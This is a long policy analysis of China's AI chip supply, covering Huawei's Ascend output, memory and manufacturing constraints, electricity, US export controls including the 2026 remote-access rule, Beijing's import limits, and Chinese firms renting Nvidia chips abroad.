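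| ByteDance | Tens of thousands from the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar; Nvidia chips rented abroad | Up to 890,000 |
| Tencent | Nvidia and Chinese chips, numbers undisclosed | 510,000 |
| Alibaba | Nvidia chips rented from Megaspeed and others; its own T-Head chips | 440,000 |
| Baidu | Nvidia chips and its own Kunlun chips | 75,000 |
| Huawei | About 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, probably at least as many at Wuhu | No estimate |
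| Meituan | A cluster of 50,000 unnamed Chinese chips | No estimate |

These figures do not measure how many chips each company holds, because capital spending covers much besides AI data centres and leaves out rented chips and earlier purchases. Nvidia's chips also provide more computing power for the money. The order of the first four companies is probably right, but any of the numbers could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

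The other companies' chips are no easier to count. Liu (2026) reported ByteDance's purchase from Iluvatar based on two anonymous sources. Meituan's cluster would equal 38,000 H100-equivalents if its chips matched the 910C, and half that if they matched the 910B. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

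Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That averages roughly 3 million H100-equivalents per company, more than there were in all of China.

### How China makes an AI chip

#### Design

Chinese companies can design competitive chips, but only within the limits of what their suppliers can make. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Huawei's main chip for 2026 would be less powerful than its predecessor and took this as a sign of manufacturing trouble. Later evidence supports that view. A teardown found that the older 910C contained logic dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through a front company, whereas Epoch AI expects the new Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC.

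#### Manufacture

SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use short-wavelength light to print very fine circuit lines onto silicon wafers. It uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead and builds up each fine pattern in several passes. Every extra pass takes time, costs money and can introduce errors. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area.

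Other foreign equipment is easier to get. The three biggest American chip-tool makers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis that KrASIA republished. China is therefore still adding capacity, even though its processes are old.

#### Yield

A simple model relates yield to the size of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

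Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these dies worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same calculation, 18% of 910C-sized dies would work, compared with 35% of 950-sized dies. Shrinking the die therefore roughly doubled the working silicon from each wafer. Actual yields are probably higher, because chipmakers can switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest. In 2025 Epoch AI cited reports of yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% for TSMC's.

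Even with low yields, SMIC can make more logic dies than Huawei can use. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of the 950's size. If 35% worked, each wafer would supply enough for about 25 chips, which use two dies each. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would then take about 3,500 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC also has to make phone chips and other companies' AI chips, but the 950s would take less than a tenth of that capacity.

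#### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by thinning memory dies to a fraction of their normal thickness, stacking eight or more of them and running thousands of copper connections vertically through the stack. US export controls cover some of the tools for making those connections. CXMT, China's largest memory company, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity, and the smaller XMC makes about a tenth as much in Epoch AI's model.

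Chinese companies have relied on HBM they stockpiled before US controls on it took effect. They bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT's HBM output is projected to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so much of the growth in 2026 won't affect chip output until 2027.

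#### Packaging

Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, the last step in making a chip, and many of the tools are outside US controls. Packaging may become a bigger problem later. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028 using processes that fit barely more transistors into the same area, so it will have to put larger dies, or more of them, into each package. If one part fails, the whole expensive package may be lost.

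### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei still depends on foreign supplies for the memory in these chips.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
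| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained revenue jumps at two distributors of Samsung memory. The total is better supported, because the Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

Huawei's expected revenue is harder to reconcile with an output of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be about $8,000 per chip. The much weaker 910B cost about $16,000 when it came out. Huawei may be keeping many chips for its own data centres, or output may be below 1.5 million.

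Huawei's 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Google's chips add to the American lead. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's AI compute production at about 80%. The rest, roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents, comes from Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlun and smaller companies such as Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads, Enflame and Iluvatar. The split among these companies is unclear. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes three quarters of CXMT's HBM, which leaves a quarter for the others.

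Domestic output would therefore be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At Horinger's cost per H100-equivalent, the capital spending of ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would buy 1.9 million. Even if only 60% of that spending went on AI data centres, they could buy everything China's chipmakers produced.

### Electricity

Power is a smaller problem for China than for the United States. Cottier and Bye describe China's energy as abundant, and Counterpoint Research's *China’s key weapons in its AI battle with the U.S* (2025) names cheap energy and Huawei's large clusters as the country's two main strengths in AI. China generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States.

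It needs that advantage because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. The computing equipment at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 1.2 kilowatts and has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so it needs roughly half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Even if the rest of the server doubled that figure, the B300 would need less than half as much power as the Ascend chips at Horinger for the same work.

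But China has too few chips for their power use to matter much nationally. At Horinger's power use per chip, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.9 gigawatts. Running them all year would take 16 terawatt-hours, less than 0.2% of China's electricity. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026, most of which will go to the United States, would draw about 7 gigawatts at the B300's rating, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. If Huawei can make more chips, cheap power lets it make up for their inefficiency by using more of them.

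### Will domestic supply grow quickly?

Optimists point to China's chip-making capacity. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Huawei is also building its own factories, three of them according to a Financial Times report cited by Geopolitechs.

The sceptics count finished chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China of the compute produced in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s that year. That is equivalent to at most 400,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's later estimate. Huawei's 950PR probably accounts for much of the difference, because it uses no HBM and a forecast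 based on HBM would miss it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because working logic dies are useless without memory. Even using SemiAnalysis's projections for CXMT, Epoch AI finds that Huawei would produce only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM. That is barely more than in 2026, because the growth in Chinese HBM would do little more than replace the stockpile and the 950PR. Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by then.

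Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The 2026 figure is much larger than the actual gap of about 25 because it leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. By 2028 China would have narrowed the memory gap considerably, but Nvidia's chips would have improved much faster than Huawei's, so more HBM alone would not be enough. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

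Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Huawei's domestically supplied output would reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% when measured by arithmetic capacity. Memory bandwidth matters most when a model writes its answers, so Chinese companies could become fairly well supplied for running models while remaining short of chips for training them. A new chip design that needs less HBM would also help, although Nvidia could copy it.

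Forecasts for 2030 depend more heavily on Chinese memory makers. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that they process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at least twelve times as many as in 2026, but under a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to start stacking logic dies in its AI chips in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to.

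Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares American compute with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. With strict US enforcement, the American lead would be 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it would grow to 17 to 1 if China's chip industry did badly, or shrink to 5 to 1 if it did well. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 if China's chip industry did badly and 3 to 1 if it did well. China's own factories therefore matter much more if it loses access to foreign chips than if it can keep renting them.

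## American and Chinese rules on chips and rented computing

A Chinese company can get American AI chips legally in three ways. It can import them, install them at a subsidiary abroad, or rent them in another company's data centre. In 2026 Washington loosened its rules on importing, restated its rules on subsidiaries and restricted renting for the first time. Beijing also limits the use of foreign chips, so American permission is not always enough.

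### The controls of 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers, and a year later BIS tightened the limits to cover them, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to the controls. The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and given many countries a quota, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it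 would not enforce the rule.

### Importing chips into China

Until January 2026, a company that applied to ship advanced AI chips to China could expect a refusal, because BIS followed a "presumption of denial". In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS switched to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. It sets the limit partly with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

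TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, the same as an H100's. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is only just covered, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is over the limit.

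To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

- exports will not delay American customers' orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them
- exports of the chip to China and Macau amount to no more than half of what US customers have received
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States
- neither the buyer nor anyone with remote access is a military or intelligence user
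- the buyer checks its customers' identities and has disclosed any remote users from China and seven other places

Buyers that rent out computing, as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu do, face a further condition. They may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from openly releasing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s.

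BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China, which suggests that the change has had a modest effect so far. But if those chips were all in one place and ran at 40% utilisation, they could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a week.

### Supplying subsidiaries abroad

The January rule relaxed the policy only for chips that go directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if the same chips are for a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore. On paper, a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting H200s at home than abroad.

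Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the chips are going. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule later moved it to a different part of the regulations. When BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the older requirement seemed to lapse too, and some exporters doubted that it still applied. BIS confirmed that it does on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The requirement covers Alibaba and Tencent, although both are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, because their headquarters are in China.

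The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. It also did not restrict renting. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could not buy a thousand H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company that had bought them legally.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting was legal because of how BIS defined an export. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that the export regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of calculations, and the chips did not move.

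The remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It restricts what data centres may do with American chips rather than redefining renting as an export.

#### Who needs a licence

Anyone who exports chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, so suppliers can't avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. The rule also covers indirect access, which should include access through a middleman who rents the chips and passes the computing on.

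The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips. The owner or operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS's usual exception for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

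"Chinese companies" is shorthand here for all the companies the rule covers. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in any of the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Chinese subsidiaries face when they try to buy chips. The rule could work as a near-ban or as a permit system, depending on what BIS approves. It also appears to exclude data centres in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported.

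#### The threshold

Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12 million. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 and a B200's about 36,000, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

This limit is less than 1% of the estimated computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. It applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. An operator therefore can't split a large cluster between neighbouring buildings and count each one separately.

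It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" based in a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster write of companies in the plural. A data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each if the limit is per customer, but only one such company if the limit is combined. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and how customers are counted towards it to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

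#### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies can still rent any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see. BIS exempts these systems because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations, and to Alibaba's shopping sites.

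The exemption may also be the hardest part of the rule to enforce. The chips that rank videos can also train language models, and an operator who sees only that the chips are busy can't tell which task they are running. Operators who want to rely on the exemption will probably need contracts that limit what customers run, and some way to check that customers comply.

#### Ninety days for existing operators

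Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they could no longer buy American chips. That threat is more serious for an operator that wants to keep expanding than for one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS also comments on whether Chinese companies' earlier remote use of chips was legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable, and operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to contest them.

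In ninety days, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimated pre-training compute of any Chinese model discussed so far, including Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3. A company that was renting a large enough cluster in November could therefore finish the training run it had under way, so the rule is more of an obstacle to its next one.

### What a company can train below the threshold

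Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s, just under the limit, for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, it gets:

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By the usual formula, that is enough compute to train a model with 19 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with that many active parameters could have several hundred billion in total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion in total, needed only slightly more compute.

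The table shows how long 750 H100s would take to repeat the pre-training of some larger models. The figure for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Just over a year |
| Qwen3.8-Max | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (assumed tokens) | More than 2 years |
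| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 50 years |

A company could therefore train a good mid-sized model on one rented cluster without a licence, but a new flagship model would take so long to train that it would be out of date before it was ready.

The rule would restrict experiments less than final training runs. On 750 H100s, training the three test models the Qwen team used to design Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would take about one day, and the team's tests of how much text to process between updates would take another three or four. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at the labs where Epoch AI could estimate the share, so the rule still permits much of the work that goes into a frontier model. But it would slow a company that wants to run dozens of such tests at once.

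A company could run separate experiments at several unconnected data centres, or use them to serve different groups of users. Pre-training one model across all of them would require the sites to exchange results constantly, and they would then almost certainly count as linked. If the company found ten unconnected sites and the limit applied to each, it would have 7,500 H100s in total.

### The five added countries and the foundries

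The second part of the rule restricts where chips can be shipped, regardless of who uses them. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

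Under this rule, a Singaporean company such as Megaspeed needs American approval for each purchase even if it has no Chinese customers. Microsoft's data centres in Malaysia do not need this approval, but the exemption covers only the five-country requirement. Microsoft would still need a licence to supply a Chinese company there with more than the threshold.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Much of the enforcement will depend on foreign governments, because they can inspect buildings in their own territory more easily than American officials can.

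The third part concerns chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless the designer had approval or the foundry could show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent company is in a country where AI chip imports require a licence, which now includes the five. Huawei used a front company to get TSMC to make its logic dies, and the change should make it harder to do the same through a front company in Singapore or Malaysia.

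### Entity lists and military-company lists

BIS's Entity List names organisations that need a licence for a much wider range of American goods. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. Being on the list now makes little difference for advanced AI chips, because every Chinese company needs a licence for those anyway. It matters more for other goods, such as software, components and chipmaking tools. Huawei's listing also restricts what foreign factories can make for it with American technology.

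BIS added 143 organisations to the list between March and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would widen the list's reach considerably by applying the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations (Gibson Dunn, *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*, 2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends this until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a listed company can set up a new subsidiary that the list does not cover until BIS adds it by name.

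The Pentagon keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies. It added Tencent in January 2025, and Tencent denied being a military company. The list restricts Pentagon contracts but does not ban chip exports, so it mainly affects AI developers' reputations and their investors.

### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

China also restricts American chips. Its officials say they worry about security, and they want Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers. Most of the restrictions have reached companies as private instructions, so outsiders know about them mainly from the press.

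In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another chip that Nvidia had made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China was requiring new state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. After Washington moved to allow sales of the H200 to China, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers were at first told not to let the chip in, and that Beijing later approved some purchases.

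These reports suggest that Beijing is rationing imports more than banning them. They also make it hard to tell how much of the shortfall in H200 sales is due to American conditions and how much to Chinese ones.

China can also retaliate by withholding materials. A 2024 Chinese rule bans, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which all have uses in the chip industry. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025, the same month BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. On 17 November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the remote-access rule. A week later, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as Wang (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. The ban was therefore still suspended in early December, but the short extension lets China reconsider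 soon.

### The case for the controls

BIS argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models for military and intelligence uses such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. On this view, the remote-access rule is a "logical extension" of the existing controls, since banning a company from buying chips makes little sense if it can rent them. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through third countries.

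Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their latest models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, so the old rules did little to stop the training they were supposed to prevent.

The argument about military use is weaker for models that already exist. Kimi K3's weights are free to download, and at one byte per parameter they would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. An army or an intelligence agency could run the model on a tiny fraction of the chips already in China. The controls can delay stronger models and limit how many copies of a model a country can run at once.

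The US government has been inconsistent about how much access Chinese companies should have to advanced chips. In January, BIS justified the H200 rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and in November it restricted the rental of the same chip. The two policies are compatible if BIS wants to know who has the chips and to keep the numbers small. But a Chinese company that gets a licence for several thousand H200s in Beijing can train a larger model than one that rents 750 in Kuala Lumpur.

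### The case against

Chinese officials object mainly to the reach of the rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called them economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its own law to business between other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the remote-access rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed and would disrupt the semiconductor supply chain, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Guo is right that American law reaches such business, because the remote-access rule can require a Malaysian company to get American permission before serving a Chinese customer in Malaysia. Whether that is justified depends on how serious the security threat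 is, and the ministries respond to the security argument only by saying that Washington stretches the concept of national security.

A second objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred on Chinese competitors. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

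The argument that American export controls help Huawei by increasing demand for its chips is weak in the short run. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu could already afford more chips than all of China's chipmakers produce, and Huawei is held back by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which extra demand will not relieve in 2027. For the same reason, selling more Nvidia H200s to China would take few customers from Huawei.

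The objection is stronger over a longer period. Companies that can't count on Nvidia have to adapt their software to Chinese chips, and each company that adapts makes it easier for the next. Chinese chipmakers can also invest with more confidence if they expect the controls to last. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes, the United States could end up having given up the Chinese market in exchange for a few years' delay. Supporters of the controls might accept that trade if they expect the most important advances in AI to come before then.

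Data-centre operators and chip companies have more practical complaints. They have to trace the direct and indirect owners of their customers under a 132-page rule that BIS issued without prior notice or public comment, as Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Earlier protests had some effect. Morrison Foerster write that the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid objections from industry and allied countries. That rule required licences worldwide, but the new one names five countries and exempts American companies from the licence requirement there. It may therefore meet less resistance in the United States than in Southeast Asia.

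## What happened when access to chips changed

Chinese developers' access to Nvidia chips changed three times between April 2025 and November 2026. They lost the H20, gained a limited supply of the H200, and then lost the freedom to rent large clusters abroad. Their response to each change gives some idea of how much they depended on the chips. But other things changed at the same time, and much of the evidence about the latest change comes from anonymous sources.

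### The loss of the H20

In April 2025 Washington restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July. In August the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell some chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s from August to October if political problems were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, so the US policy change did little to restore the supply.

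Meanwhile, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving more of the training of their latest models to data centres in Southeast Asia, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechSpot. The report's anonymous sources said the shift began after the April restriction.

The loss of the H20 probably sped up a move abroad that had already begun, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The H20 is better suited to inference, so losing it should have hurt inference more than training. The Trump administration also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which removed a legal threat to leasing abroad. Some operators in the region had started expanding a year earlier.

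The change in access to chips had no visible effect on Chinese models. Their average lag on Epoch AI's index hardly changed, and Qwen3.8-Max probably took about four times as much training compute as Qwen3-235B did in 2025. Either the H20 mattered little for training, or rented chips more than made up for its loss.

DeepSeek offers a rough comparison, because it reportedly kept training in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled. Its V4-Pro was about three months further behind on the index than the Alibaba and Moonshot models released between April and July 2026. That gap would fit with renting chips abroad having helped, but DeepSeek is only one company, and it differs from the others in much more than where it gets its chips.

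### How the leases work

A company from outside China buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a data centre and keeps legal control of them. The Chinese developer signs a long-term lease or usage agreement for part of the cluster, trains its model remotely and keeps the result. The chips are from the same families American labs use, and fast networks connect them, so the developer can run its existing software with few changes.

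Moonshot reportedly signed and then cancelled a $150 million contract with a Southeast Asian cloud company for access to Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia from 2027. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half in advance, compared with the usual 15% or so, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026), which cites The Information. The large deposit may mean that the cloud company already saw a risk of losing the customer.

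At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, $150 million would pay for 75 million hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 10²⁶ FLOP, or five to ten times the estimated pre-training compute of Kimi K3. That might be enough for one new flagship model and the research behind it. Even spread over three years, those hours would average about 2,900 H100s, nearly four times the licence threshold.

### Megaspeed

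Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba, grew its assets from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 and its revenue from zero to $294 million, according to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

At around $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $3 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the revenue is equivalent to renting out about 17,000 chips for a full year. The two figures are compatible if many of the chips arrived late in the year. Even 17,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, about 20 times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. It is unclear from the revenue figures how much of this computing went to training.

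The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that chips were going to China. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore is still investigating the company and six people. Malaysia is looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported imported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

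Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It also says it cooperated with the American inspections and has hired a US law firm to lead a count of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The investigations concern whether chips were sent to China, which would have broken US rules. Renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia was legal at the time. Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips can't all be counted as computing that Chinese companies rented abroad, because an unknown number may have been smuggled into China and some may have served customers from other countries.

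Nvidia's "no sell" decision stopped new sales to Megaspeed, but the chips Megaspeed had already installed kept running, and Chinese companies could also turn to other operators. Blocking one operator apparently did little to slow the move to Southeast Asia, which the Financial Times' sources described as steady after April 2025.

### How many H200s arrived

For six months after BIS relaxed its policy on H200s in January 2026, almost none reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the number shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia's first H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*), or less than $890 million.

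Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on an earnings call covered in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, up from fewer than 30,000 the quarter before.

Fewer H200s seem to have reached the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to two anonymous sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, one anonymous source told Reuters. Grunewald estimates that roughly 40,000 have entered mainland China, and four companies with 10,000 each would account for all of them.

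About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so Nvidia or its partners must still own most of them. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers.

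If the figure is right, Beijing is keeping out compute equal to more than half of what all of China's chipmakers will produce in 2026. Every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Officials reportedly want companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. In July The Information reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and that Beijing wanted companies to use H200s for training and prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

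The shortage shows in unofficial prices. By late October, a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to one anonymous source.

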